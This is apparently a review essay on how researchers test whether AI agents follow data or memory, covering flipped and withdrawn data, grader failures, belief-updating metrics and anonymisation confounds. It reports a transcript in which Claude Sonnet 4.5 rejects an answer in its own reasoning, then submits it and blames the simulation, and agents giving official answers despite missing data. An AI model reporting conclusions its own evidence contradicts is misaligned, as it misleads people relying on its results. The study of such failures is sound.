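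Some results also fit poorly with the simple account that knowing the answer stops a model from following the data. The Claude agents followed flips in 62% of runs where their no-data answer was correct and in 57% of the others. If knowing the answer were the main obstacle, the first figure should be lower. This comparison mixes different questions, so it is much weaker evidence than the anonymisation experiment. But one anonymised task also counts against the simple account. The models still answered it correctly without data 80% of the time, because they recognised the study from the background text, yet the reported averages imply that the Claude models followed its flip in all nine runs. Perhaps the gene names matter not only because they help the model recall the answer, but also because they make a particular measurement look wrong.

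### Graders that miss the edit

Zhang and Li also tested the graders, which were given the original answer key and no information about the edits. They paired runs on flipped data, one that followed the flip and one that did not, and calculated how often the run that followed it got the higher score, counting ties as half. This fraction would be near 1 for a good grader, and it was 0.11 for BAISBench's official score.

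For the official score, this result follows almost entirely from the scoring rule, which compares the answer with the old key and so gives zero to every answer that follows the flip. The 0.11 apparently comes from ties with runs that chose a third option, which also got zero. The language model judges are more interesting because they could read a condensed transcript of the analysis and might have noticed that the results contradicted the key. Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge got 0.12 and GPT-5.6-Sol got 0.10. When the prompt added that matching the key was not enough and that the agent's own analysis had to support its answer, these figures rose to 0.83 and 0.73.

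Both judges gave too much credit to some answers after a withdrawal. In one case, Zhang and Li removed all samples from deep tooth decay, and three agents on different platforms each noted that the samples were missing. All three still gave the official answer, a gene called VCAM1. The usual Claude judge gave each of them 7 out of 10 with its original prompt and 3 with the stricter one.

Strict numerical grading can hide the fact that an agent followed a change in the data. Zhang and Li also used four problems from GeneBench-Pro, a set of genetics problems with simulated data described in OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026). Because the data are simulated, the correct result is known exactly, and the agent's answer must fall within a set tolerance of it. In one problem, Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a difference of 1.87, where the true value was 2.40. When Zhang and Li swapped the two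 groups, its estimate became −1.87 and the true value −2.40. The estimate changed exactly as it should have, but both answers were outside the tolerance and scored zero.

Zhang and Li therefore also checked whether an agent's second answer was the correct transformation of its own first answer. For the Claude models, this was true in 53% of cases. Repeated runs on unchanged data agreed in only 47%, so much of the inconsistency is ordinary variation between runs. The models had little to recall in these problems and seem to have been limited by the precision of their analysis.

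### An "insufficient data" option

Many agents may have kept the official answer after a withdrawal because they had to choose one of the options. Zhang and Li repeated the experiment with an extra option stating that the data were insufficient to determine the answer.

| Version | Claude agents choosing the new option | Score without the option | Score with the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 95% | 97% |
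| Withdrawn | 57% | 77% | 31% |
| Flipped | 6% | 30% | 21% |

The option more than halved the score on withdrawn evidence and did not hurt performance on intact data. After Zhang and Li deleted the gene TMPRSS2 from one dataset, Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the gene was absent but still gave the official answer, as a "low-confidence extrapolation". When the new option was available, it chose that instead. Much of the apparent reliance on memory after withdrawals therefore came from the answer format. The option may also have prompted agents to consider that something was missing, and a real dataset wouldn't include such a prompt. It helped much less with flips, as expected, because flipped data still support an answer.

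### A small multiple-choice sample

The 18 questions come from 13 studies, and a single question can noticeably change the averages. In two tasks the Claude agents never followed the flip, and in six they kept full credit in every run after the withdrawal. The sample also includes only questions that one statistic can decide. Many scientific questions require an analyst to combine several results, which makes it much harder to construct an edit with a known correct response.

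Multiple-choice questions make recall and elimination easier because the correct answer is always among the options. An open question about the marker gene would have forced an agent with no PECAM1 column either to name a gene it could not measure or to report the problem. Text allows more natural tests of this kind. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) deletes the passage that gives a museum founder's birthplace. The agent should then still identify the founder but report that the evidence no longer establishes the birthplace.

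The questions also come from published findings that the models mostly knew, and in every flip the familiar answer was true and the evidence false. When a scientist discovers something new, the evidence is true and the familiar answer is wrong. An agent that sticks to established biology when someone has swapped two columns might still accept a real anomaly if repeated measurements confirmed it. To test this, evaluators could use unpublished findings that contradict the textbooks and let the agent request a second, independent dataset before it answers.

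## Measuring beliefs and choices as well as success

An agent that does badly in a series of experiments may be relying too heavily on its prior, or it may be abandoning a good prior after a few noisy results. These two problems can produce the same score but need opposite remedies. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to estimate what the agent believed after each round and look at what it chose to test. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) did both in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, while varying the background information.

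### Three prompts for the same search

Akke and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-4.7 on seven datasets about proteins, peptides, chemical reactions, solar-cell molecules and metal catalysts. In each of ten rounds, the model proposed a batch of 3 to 10 candidates and then saw their results. One reaction had 1,728 possible combinations of base, ligand, solvent, temperature and concentration, and the model could try 50. (A ligand is a molecule that attaches to the metal catalyst and changes how well it works.)

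| Prompt | How one ligand appears | What the model can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Full names | X-Phos, very bulky, electron-rich | Memory of the compound and general chemistry |
| Descriptors without names | ligand1, very bulky, electron-rich | General chemistry |
| Bare categories | An arbitrary label such as "Lamborghini" | Only the results |

The bare version also hides the purpose of the search, so the model has to optimise an unknown function. Removing the names has less effect in the three datasets about proteins and peptides, because the amino acids kept their names. Even without names, the models could easily have identified the amino acids from any descriptors.

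Background information was worth about one batch of experiments compared with bare categories, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 2.58 batches, so the true benefit could be zero or as much as a quarter of the whole search. Full names and descriptors often led to similar scores, so most of the benefit probably came from general chemistry rather than memories of particular compounds. No version of the agent clearly beat the average of the conventional statistical methods.

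In some cases the names did obvious harm. The best ligand for the reaction above is CgMe-PPh, which is obscure, while X-Phos is famous. GPT-5.4 used CgMe-PPh in 48.5% of its proposals with bare categories but in only 5.6% with full names, less than if it had picked among the 12 ligands at random. With full names it used X-Phos 63.3% of the time. In a fifth of its searches GPT-5.4 never mentioned CgMe-PPh, so its low use of the ligand does not always mean it ignored evidence. A strong prior can keep a model from collecting the results that would correct that prior.

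Akke and colleagues also found a dataset that the models seemed to have memorised. It contains 192 perovskites, a family of crystals used in solar cells. When given full names, every model consistently put one of the three best perovskites in its first batch of three, which would happen about 5% of the time by chance. The models stopped doing this when given only descriptors. The researchers left the dataset out of the main results and kept it as a check that their prompts can detect recall.

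### Reading beliefs from text and choices

Akke and colleagues estimated beliefs in two ways. In one, another language model, GPT-5-mini, read the agent's written reasoning and judged how probable the agent considered each ligand, solvent and so on to be part of the best candidate. The other used only the proposed batch. If a component has n options and the batch contains b candidates, of which c use a particular option, the estimated belief in that option is

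(c + 1) / (n + b)

With 12 ligands and a batch of five, a ligand that appears in three candidates gets 4/17, or 24%, and one that appears in none gets 6%. Even a ligand that appears in all five gets only 35%, so this method can't show certainty.

The two estimates had a correlation of 0.76. Some of that agreement may arise because the judge had access to the agent's final choices. But the judge didn't just copy them, since in 35% of batches an option with the highest judged belief was absent from the batch. Neither method can represent a belief about combinations, such as a high temperature being good only with a certain ligand.

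A deeper problem with estimating beliefs from choices is that a good experimenter often tests things it doesn't expect to be best. If an agent tries ligands 1 to 5 in one round and 6 to 10 in the next, the estimate of its beliefs will change sharply, even though its actual beliefs may have hardly changed.

### Excess movement and the Martingale score

A rational learner's next belief should, on average, equal its current one, because if it expected to be more confident tomorrow, it should already be more confident today. Mathematicians call this the martingale property, and Falck and colleagues test for it.

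In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turned this into a measure of how much beliefs should move. They define uncertainty as π(1 − π) for a belief π in a yes-or-no question, and movement as the sum of squared changes in belief. *Excess movement* is movement minus the fall in uncertainty. In their example, someone watches two fair coin tosses and updates the probability that both will be heads.

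| Tosses | Belief in two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The average movement is 3/16, or about 0.19. Uncertainty also falls by 3/16, from ¼ × ¾ to zero, so the average excess is zero. Someone who jumped to 80% after the first head would have an average movement of 0.35, because half of those jumps would have to be reversed.

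The equality holds for any kind of evidence. If π′ is the next belief and its average is π, then

average of (π′ − π)² = average of π′² − π² = π(1 − π) − average of π′(1 − π′)

The left side is the expected movement and the right side is the expected fall in uncertainty. Akke and colleagues use a version that allows more than two options, which gives twice these values when there are only two.

The other measure comes from He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*. They fit a straight line that predicts each change in belief from the belief before it:

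change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant

The slope M is the *Martingale score*. It is zero for a rational learner because the earlier belief can't predict the change. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. A negative slope means that high beliefs tend to fall and low ones to rise. Overreaction produces this pattern because when new results push a belief too high, later results usually bring it down.

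Augenblick and Rabin show that neglecting the prior and overweighting new evidence both make beliefs move too much, so excess movement does not identify the source of an overreaction. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, a model may be shrinking the prior odds or inflating the likelihood ratio.

A bad prior can produce the same pattern even when an agent updates perfectly. Suppose an agent gives one of two options a 90% chance of being best, but options it rates this highly are best only 60% of the time. If it then sees conclusive data, its belief in the favoured option falls on average from 90% to 60%, and its belief in the other rises from 10% to 40%, which gives a slope of −0.75. Both measures are zero only for a rational learner whose starting probabilities are accurate on average.

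### Measurement error that looks like overreaction

Nobody can observe a model's beliefs exactly, and random error in the estimates makes even a rational agent seem to overreact. If the judge estimates a belief too high in one round, its next estimate will probably be lower, so the belief appears to move back.

Let the measured belief be b = β + e, where β is the true belief and e is an independent error with variance σ². The next measurement is b′ = β′ + e′, so the measured change is (β′ − β) + e′ − e. The current error e raises the measured belief and lowers the measured change, which adds −σ² to their covariance. For a rational agent the true change and the true belief have zero covariance, so only the error contributes:

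slope = −σ² / (variance of β + σ²)

If the true beliefs have a variance of 0.04 and the errors a variance of 0.01, the slope is −0.01/0.05 = −0.2. Those errors have a typical size of 10 percentage points, which isn't extreme for a judge that turns prose into probabilities. The errors also raise excess movement by 2σ² per update, because each measured change contains two of them.

Akke and colleagues correct the slope by using the belief from one round earlier:

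corrected slope = covariance(b′ − b, previous b) / covariance(b, previous b)

The error in the previous reading is not part of the change from this round to the next, so the bias disappears. They tested the correction on a simulated rational agent, with noise matched to the noise in the judged beliefs. The uncorrected slope was −0.035, and the corrected slope was 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero.

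The correction works only if errors in different rounds are unrelated. A judge that misunderstands an agent's reasoning in one round may well do so again in the next. If half of each error carried over, the rational agent in the example above would still have a corrected slope of about −0.06.

### Overreaction under all three prompts

After these corrections, Akke and colleagues found positive excess movement and a negative slope under all three prompts and in every round. Beliefs moved about three times as much in the first update as in later ones. The pattern was the same whether they estimated beliefs from reasoning or choices. They conclude that the models overreact to new data and that the results "rule out entrenchment".

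The results count against the idea that these models generally keep their first beliefs, but they don't rule out that the models do so in particular cases. GPT-5.4's neglect of CgMe-PPh would hardly affect either measure, since its belief in that ligand could stay low throughout the search.

The first update is also weaker evidence of overreaction than its size suggests. Bare categories give no reason to prefer one label to another, so any preference in a model's first batch should on average fade, even if the model then updates perfectly. With full names, the first beliefs may be overconfident. Akke and colleagues say that the extracted beliefs were overconfident, but their check compares the probability that an option is *best* with whether it is among the top third. Perfectly accurate beliefs would also do badly on that check. The slope correction can't be applied to the first update,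 because it needs a belief from the round before. The later rounds are more convincing, since by then much of a model's confidence presumably comes from results.

Models overreacted to batches of five experiments, but in the beam tasks they learned much less from each contradicting example than it supported. Both results could come from a tendency to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. The beam examples contained no noise, whereas five experiments provide little information about 1,728 combinations. Akke and colleagues point to earlier card-drawing experiments in which people showed this tendency, and in which language models also overreacted when the evidence was weak.

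### Entrenchment without new results

He and colleagues found the opposite pattern in six older models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models reasoned about forecasting questions, debates from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference had accepted a research paper, given its abstract and reviews. GPT-4o judged the belief expressed at each stage of the reasoning. When a single model reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions.

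The average slope was 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for the Reddit debates. With a slope of 0.1, if two beliefs are 50 percentage points apart, the higher one gains 5 points on the lower at each step. The published average for paper review is 0.086, but this appears to be an average of absolute values. The signed average of the table's entries is 0.057. The three negative slopes all came from paper review, when models were prompted to hold to their initial view. This is odd because that prompt should have produced the strongest entrenchment.

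Measurement error can't easily explain the positive slopes. He and colleagues did not correct for it, but independent errors lower the slope, so the true values may be higher than the published ones. A more serious alternative explanation is that the models started out too cautious. A forecaster who says 60% about events that happen 80% of the time should become more confident after thinking harder, which would also give a positive slope. In forecasting, however, combinations of model and prompt with larger slopes tended to have less accurate predictions. That fits harmful entrenchment better than a sensible loss of caution, although the correlation can't establish that entrenchment caused the errors.

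The two studies are compatible because they measure different kinds of updating. In the study by He and colleagues, the models reasoned further between the first belief and the last but received no new evidence. In the chemistry searches, each new belief followed a batch of results. The same model could become more confident in its first idea as it reasons within a round, then drop that idea too quickly when results arrive. Nobody seems to have measured both effects in the same models. To do so, an evaluator should record the model's belief before the results arrive, immediately afterward, and again once the model has finished reasoning.

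### Choices close to earlier experiments

Akke and colleagues also measured how far the language models' proposals were from earlier experiments. They calculated the share of each proposal's components that differed from the most similar candidate already tested, and compared it with the share for a random choice. The share was about 30 percentage points lower than random for the language models, 25 points lower for a greedy statistical method that always picks the highest predicted value, and 15 points lower for one that also favors candidates with uncertain predictions. The figure for language models was nearly the same with full names and with bare categories, so background information can't be the main reason they stayed close to earlier experiments.

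A second analysis estimated how strongly predicted results and uncertainty each influenced the models' choices. With full names, if two candidates had the same predicted result but one was a standard deviation more uncertain, the models were about a twentieth as likely to choose the more uncertain one. This analysis is only partly independent of the first, because the statistical model behind it assigns more uncertainty to candidates that differ more from tested ones, so both analyses largely measure distance from tested candidates.

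Exploration came up in 92% of the written reasoning traces. Yet how strongly a trace expressed an intention to explore had no correlation with how much the proposals differed from earlier ones, and correlated only weakly with how many new options they covered. The models did act on what they wrote in a narrow sense, since 94% of their exploratory hypotheses named at least one option that appeared in the next batch. But a model might "explore" a new solvent, for example, while keeping the ligand, base, temperature and concentration the same, so the new experiment would be very similar to an earlier one. Adding one sentence that told the models to consider the whole search space and reduce uncertainty barely changed how far they searched.

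To find the cause, Akke and colleagues gave the models a statistical tool that suggests candidates and removed the table of earlier results from the prompt, so the models could learn from the data only through the tool. The models then explored considerably more. In a separate comparison with two of the models, removing the table mattered more than a change made to the tool at the same time. The models therefore seem to stay close to the results they are shown. But some of the extra exploration may be due to the tool, since a model that can't see the data has little basis for overruling the tool's suggestions.

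Akke and colleagues describe this closeness as a failure of competence that keeps the models' decisions suboptimal. The mismatch between the models' words and their choices supports calling it a failure of competence, but removing the table did not reliably improve the scores. Changing one component at a time is also a standard way to find out what that component does.

Searching close to known results can work very well or badly, depending on the problem. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (Redko, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026), three language models had 50 attempts to find the lowest point of hidden mathematical functions. The models searched narrowly. On functions with many low points, they beat CMA-ES, a standard search algorithm, on an average of 82 of 100 problems. On problems based on physical systems, where the lowest point tends to be isolated, they beat it on only 40 of 100.

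Akke and colleagues suggest that models could seem insensitive to permuted feedback because they stay close to the items in the prompt, which are the same after the results are permuted. But when Redko and colleagues gave models ten random points and their values, the next proposal was always closer to the best of those points than to any other. A model that searches this way would move elsewhere if someone permuted the values.

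### Feedback on familiar and unfamiliar code

The main experiment by Redko and colleagues tests whether a model has to know a field well to benefit from feedback. Three models wrote kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, and revised them over five rounds. In each round they received compiler errors and test results. They wrote some kernels in CUDA, a widely used language, and others in TVM IR, a much rarer one that the models had probably seen less of in training.

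| Language | Correct kernels, round 1 | Correct kernels, round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 34% | 45% |
| TVM IR | 56% | 43% |

These are averages over three models, two levels of difficulty and two ranges of input size. Results improved for CUDA in 11 of the 12 combinations and got worse for TVM IR in all 12. Redko and colleagues conclude that feedback helps when a model has strong knowledge of the language and can do harm when it doesn't.

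The averages may also have a simpler explanation. The agents kept rewriting working kernels to make them faster, so each round could break some programs as well as repair others. A group that starts with many correct kernels has more that can break, and the two languages ended with almost the same rate of correct kernels. But this can't be the whole explanation. On the harder tasks with standard input sizes, DeepSeek-V4-Pro started at nearly the same rate in both languages, then rose from 43% to 73% in CUDA and fell from 44% to 35% in TVM IR.

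Language familiarity is still only one possible cause, as Redko and colleagues acknowledge, because the tasks also differed. In CUDA, the model had to translate a program from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, while in TVM IR it started from a version that was already correct. Feedback could still have been useful when the share of correct kernels fell, since a user can keep the best version from any round. The improvement relative to the first version was larger in TVM IR.

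For unusually small inputs, a conventional program that learns from measured running times produced a faster kernel than the language models in 65–71% of cases. At standard sizes the two were roughly level. The measurements therefore contained information that the language models did not use well. In a separate test, models that knew the input size kept choosing the same few settings regardless of size, even when prompted to pay attention to it. The input size was correct and relevant, but because the models failed to use it, a test that removed it would have found no effect.

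### Coding transcripts for ignored evidence

Researchers can also study updating by reading what an agent wrote and marking where it used or neglected its evidence. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on tasks such as identifying an unknown molecule or the metals in a solution. They annotated the reasoning in only a small sample of these runs, 626 according to the paper's appendix and 619 according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*

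Claude Sonnet 4.5 coded each run by labelling its steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements or commitments, then drawing links between them, for example from a result to the judgement it informed. A run counted as ignoring evidence if it contained a result that no later step used, which happened in 68% of runs. In 53% of runs the agent stated a hypothesis that it never tested, and in 71% it never revised a hypothesis. Contrary evidence led to a revision in only 26% of runs.

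The 68% is the share of runs with at least one unused result, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. If an agent leaves 5% of its results unused, a run with 5 results has a 23% chance of including at least one unused result, and a run with 30 has a 79% chance. This probably explains much of the difference between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored evidence in 81% of its runs and GPT-OSS-120B in 35%, but Claude also used its tools the most of the three models and was the most successful. It revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence in 41% of runs, compared with 13% for GPT-OSS-120B.

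The coding rules raise the rate of ignored evidence further, because they count every response from a tool as evidence, including a list of files. The rate was higher on routine computing tasks (82%) than on tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%), although agents did much better on the routine ones. A run without revision isn't necessarily a failure either, because the first hypothesis may have been right.

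Human experts agreed with 95.7% of Claude's labels and links. But they apparently reviewed the ones Claude had produced. Whether evidence counts as ignored depends on links Claude did not draw, which reviewers can easily overlook.

Some individual transcripts are much more persuasive than the totals. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the spectrum of a proposed molecule and saw a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had three. It wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer and blamed the simulation for the mismatch. The transcript shows, without any intervention, that the agent had the contrary evidence, understood it and still gave the answer it had rejected.

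More often, an agent doesn't mention a result, and we can't tell from the transcript whether the result influenced its answer. Zhang and Li's example of two agents with the same transcript illustrates this. Like the hypothesis counts in PhysGym, the codes describe what an agent wrote, not what determined its answer. The coding also covered only agents that wrote out their reasoning between actions.

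Ríos-García and colleagues did carry out one intervention, in which they started new runs with steps copied from earlier successful or failed ones. In the tasks of identifying molecules and metals, copying the first steps of a successful run barely helped, while copying nearly all the steps of a failed run cut the success rate to 12% or less. The researchers take this as a sign that faulty reasoning anchors the agent. But the copied steps include actions as well as reasoning, and the program repeated those actions. In the metals task the sample is limited, so a failed start may have used up material that the agent needed.

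A narrower intervention would test the codes directly. Evaluators could return to the point where an agent received a result it was coded as ignoring and change only that result, much as Chan and Mora Jimenez reassigned the scores in finished searches. If the final answer changed more than it does between repeated runs with the original result, the agent had used the evidence without saying so.

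## What else changes when background information is hidden

When a model's score drops after anonymisation, researchers often conclude that it had memorised the original tasks. This assumes that new names don't make a task harder and that the grading treats both versions alike. In *ALIAS*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) tested both assumptions on formal specifications, which state exactly how a computer system may behave, written in the language TLA+. TLA+ comes with a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach, so they could confirm that a renamed specification still worked.

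### Required names that the prompt leaves out

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 wrote specifications from English descriptions for 111 benchmark tasks. Bisharat and colleagues then replaced the author-chosen names with random strings and reran the tasks. Claude's share of correct specifications fell from 28.3% to 18.2%, and GPT-5's fell from 9.2% to 7.0%.

The benchmark checks each answer with a file that lists required items by name, and 78 of the 111 task descriptions leave out at least one of those names. One task describes a barrier where processes wait for one another. Its file requires the properties TypeOK and BarrierProperty, but the description mentions neither. A model might guess TypeOK, a common convention, but after the renaming, the file requires Octvcq and Bvwcdylhaazalut instead.

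On those 78 tasks, Claude's score fell from 11.3% to zero, which accounts for about 8 of the 10 points lost overall. On the other 33 it fell from 68.5% to 61.2%, a drop that could be due to chance. Only 77 of the 333 unstated names in the original tasks follow a convention, so Claude may have recalled some of them. But its score would fall to zero after renaming whether it had guessed the names or remembered them, so the drop can't distinguish recall from guessing.

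For 90 of the tasks, the researchers could also grade answers by behaviour, ignoring the names. On these tasks, Claude's drop shrank from 10.4 points to 3.1, and GPT-5's from 2.4 points to zero. The 95% interval for Claude runs from a gain of 0.9 points to a loss of 7.3, so new names may still lower its score by several points. The behaviour grader rejects some reasonable answers, such as ones with TRUE and FALSE where the reference uses 1 and 0. If every answer that passed only the name-based check counts as correct, Claude's drop is 5.1 points.

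### Models trained on the answers

A positive control is a case where the evaluator knows an effect is present, so a working test should detect it. Bisharat and colleagues created one by fine-tuning two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, each on a different half of the tasks, so that every task was familiar to one copy and new to the other. They did the same with Gemma 4 31B. The table shows percentage points under behaviour grading.

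| Model | Gain from training on a task | Drop after renaming, trained tasks | Drop after renaming, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 7.6 | 8.2 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.0 | 4.9 | 1.3 |

Renaming lowered Gemma's score by 4.9 points on tasks it had trained on, and lowered Qwen's by the same amount on tasks it had not trained on. An evaluator who saw only the drop could not tell which model had trained on the tasks being tested. Both models dropped more on the trained tasks, but the difference of about 3.5 points could be due to chance. The researchers say that memory plays no part in the drop on the other tasks. This claim is too strong because the specifications are public and may have been in either model's original training data.

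These models had trained on each specification together with its description. Another pair trained on the raw files alone, which is how the files would normally appear in training data from a public repository. In this pair, training on a file showed no clear effect on correctness, raising the score by 2.7 points with an interval from −0.2 to 5.8. But the training did change the models, since in 106 of 110 tasks the copy trained on the file assigned the file's exact text a higher probability than the other copy did.

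The raw-file result shows that the correctness test can miss memory that the researchers had trained into the model. Without such a control, an unchanged score after renaming could mean either that a model remembers nothing or that the test is insensitive. However, the fine-tuning was light (three passes over each file, updating a small set of added weights), so it may have left weaker memories than full training would. The scores were also only 12–14%, which left little room for a drop.

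### Lost information

Anonymisation can remove facts that a task needs. An announcement of 10,000 layoffs is bad news from a struggling retailer but possibly good news from a profitable technology firm, and a reader who sees only "FIRM_1" and "NUMBER_1" can't tell which it is. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, use this example to explain why hiding names might weaken financial predictions.

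One study used GPT-4o mini to estimate the risk of a credit downgrade from companies' earnings calls. All the calls in the main test took place after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised the outcomes. When the risk score from the full text was one standard deviation higher, the chance of an actual downgrade was 6.1 percentage points higher. With two kinds of anonymised text, the differences were 4.7 and 4.9 points. Keeping the numbers, or the names of companies and people, recovered more of the original score than keeping the places.

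This rules out memory of the downgrades as the main cause of the loss, but not the use of pretrained knowledge. The pretraining data may have included information that a company was already in trouble, which is useful background rather than a memorised answer. A test that hides the company's name removes both kinds of information.

Sometimes the anonymised question has no answer. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on eleven benchmarks, replacing names and other identifying details with placeholders. One question gives the price of a euro as $1.36 yesterday and $1.40 today and asks what happened to the currency, which is impossible to answer when both prices are hidden. On RGB, a test of answering questions from retrieved documents, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32 after anonymisation.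 An evaluator can check that the anonymised material still determines the answer, as Zhang and Li did by recomputing a statistic on every edited dataset.

The same problem affects a result from *LLM-ACES* (Abhyankar, Li and colleagues, 2026), which had Qwen3-32B search for the equations behind 63 systems that change over time, such as pendulums and animal populations. In each of 100 rounds, the model received its best equation so far, along with that equation's error, and proposed new ones. It recovered the exact equations for 17 systems when given the original names and descriptions, but for only 2 when the systems were anonymised. The researchers conclude that the model had recalled many of the equations.

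The fall from 17 to 2 is unlikely to be due to chance, but lost information could explain it. A model that knows it is dealing with a pendulum has reason to try a sine function, even if it doesn't remember the equation. Without the name, it had little to reason from except an error score. The anonymised data still contained enough information for most systems. In the researchers' full method, the language model only suggests which mathematical operations to try, while other parts of the method fit the equations numerically and collect more data. This method found the right form for about 70% of the equations in the anonymised systems. The same numerical program, with a different way of choosing data and no language model, found 62%. These scores ignore the values of constants, so they are more lenient than scores for exact recovery. Still, they suggest that the result of 2 out of 63 reflects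 the search procedure as much as memory.

A better test of recall would keep the names and alter the equations, as NewtonBench does with laws of physics.

### Labels that are hard to follow

New names can also make it harder for models to keep track of what refers to what. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict the output of computer programs, a task in which the names of variables and functions shouldn't matter. They changed these names in four ways. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions on 96 programs from LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems.

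| Model | Original names | Numbered placeholders | Look-alike strings | Terms from another field | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Of the four methods, look-alike strings such as long rows of ones did the most harm to every model, and misleading names did much less. All four methods remove the original names, so they should do similar harm if the names mattered mainly as cues for recall. Difficulty in telling the labels apart explains the difference better than blocked recall. The pattern was weaker on a second set of 37 programs, where the look-alikes did the most harm to only two of the four models.

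Le and colleagues attribute the drops largely to memorisation, and they found some direct evidence of it. When they gave the programs new inputs, Llama 4 Maverick sometimes returned the correct output for the old input. It did this for 9 programs with the original names and for 5 with look-alike strings, a difference of 4. Its score on the unchanged inputs fell by the equivalent of 23 programs. The test probably underestimates memorisation, because a familiar input may trigger more recall than a new one, but 4 programs is still far fewer than 23.

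Removing the distinctions between names can lower a model's score more than removing the names themselves. On MUSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles, Deußer and colleagues report that GPT-4o mini scored 0.73 with the original text, 0.70 when each person or place had its own consistent placeholder, and 0.52 when a single marker replaced every name. An evaluator who used only the single marker would greatly overestimate how much the model relied on knowing who the people were.

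Placeholders may also hurt performance partly because models aren't used to them. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on text in which labels such as PERSON184 replaced the names, then fine-tuned and tested them on text with the same kind of labels. On SQuAD, a reading test, the model from the largest training run scored 56.7%, compared with 49.8% for a matching model trained and tested on ordinary text. Placeholders therefore don't necessarily make reading harder for a model that is used to them. They may even make it easier by marking the words that could be the answer.

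An evaluator should also measure what the renaming destroyed. Asjad (2026), in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, studied code that a program had reconstructed from finished software, with labels such as param_1 in place of the lost names. Claude Sonnet 5 had to suggest better names. In one condition, Asjad gave every variable a new label and used it consistently. In another, each occurrence of a variable got its own random label, so one variable appeared under several names. Two occurrences of the same variable then still shared a label in 28% of cases, about what chance would produce. This check was worthwhile because Asjad's first program had kept all of these links, although it was meant to break them.

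Even this scrambling had no detectable effect. On 20 unpublished functions that Asjad wrote for the study, Claude's names were about as close to the real ones as before. Claude could not have memorized these functions, but a loop that adds 1 to a number suggests the name "count" whatever the label is, and scrambling leaves the operations in place. Asjad acknowledges this explanation. The test could also have missed an effect of up to 0.056 on the similarity score, which is large compared with the 0.072 by which Claude's names beat chance.

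### Recognition without names

Anonymisation may also leave enough clues for the model to recognise the original. After a standard program masked the names and numbers in the earnings calls, GPT-4o mini could still identify 67% of the companies. It could identify 9% after a more thorough method, which rewrites the text and tests whether the company can still be recognised. Yet Wu and colleagues found that the two methods weakened the downgrade predictions by nearly the same amount. If the loss came mainly from failing to recognise the company, the thorough method should have weakened the predictions much more.

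Descriptions can identify a person or system without naming it. Cohen and colleagues point out that a reference to the 44th president of a powerful country is easy to decode, and that their anonymisation missed 10–13% of names. In LLM-ACES, one anonymised equation describes a falling object and contains the constant 9.81, the acceleration due to gravity in metres per second squared. A model that found this number in the data could guess what the equation describes.

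A program's structure can also identify it. De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) found in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* that renaming alone rarely impaired models that fix bugs, but adding it to changes in the code's structure made the losses larger. This may be because either the names or the structure is enough for recognition, or because two changes make the code harder to read. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) rightly cautions that stable results after such edits are not strong evidence against memorisation.

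Tests for recognition need controls as well, because specifications share a lot of standard text that a model can reproduce without remembering a particular file. Bisharat and colleagues showed Claude the first part of each of the 111 published specifications and asked it to continue the file. For 46 of them, its answer contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the real file. It produced matches this long for 25 of the renamed files too, though nobody had published those. Renaming also did not hurt performance more on the tasks with these long matches than on the others.

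### Scores that rise

Hiding names can improve a model's score. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, anonymisation raised the scores of four of the five models that Deußer and colleagues tested. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 0.70 to 0.78, while GPT-4o mini fell from 0.61 to 0.60. The researchers suggest that familiar names trigger false associations, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. If they are right, the errors that disappear should mostly be misconceptions associated with the hidden names.

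Hiding information can also raise a score for uninteresting reasons. In one medical example from Deußer and colleagues, anonymisation hid three of the four answer options, and the model received full marks for choosing option A, the only one it could still read. They call this gain coincidental, but the correct answer printed with the example is C, so the gain looks like a grading error.

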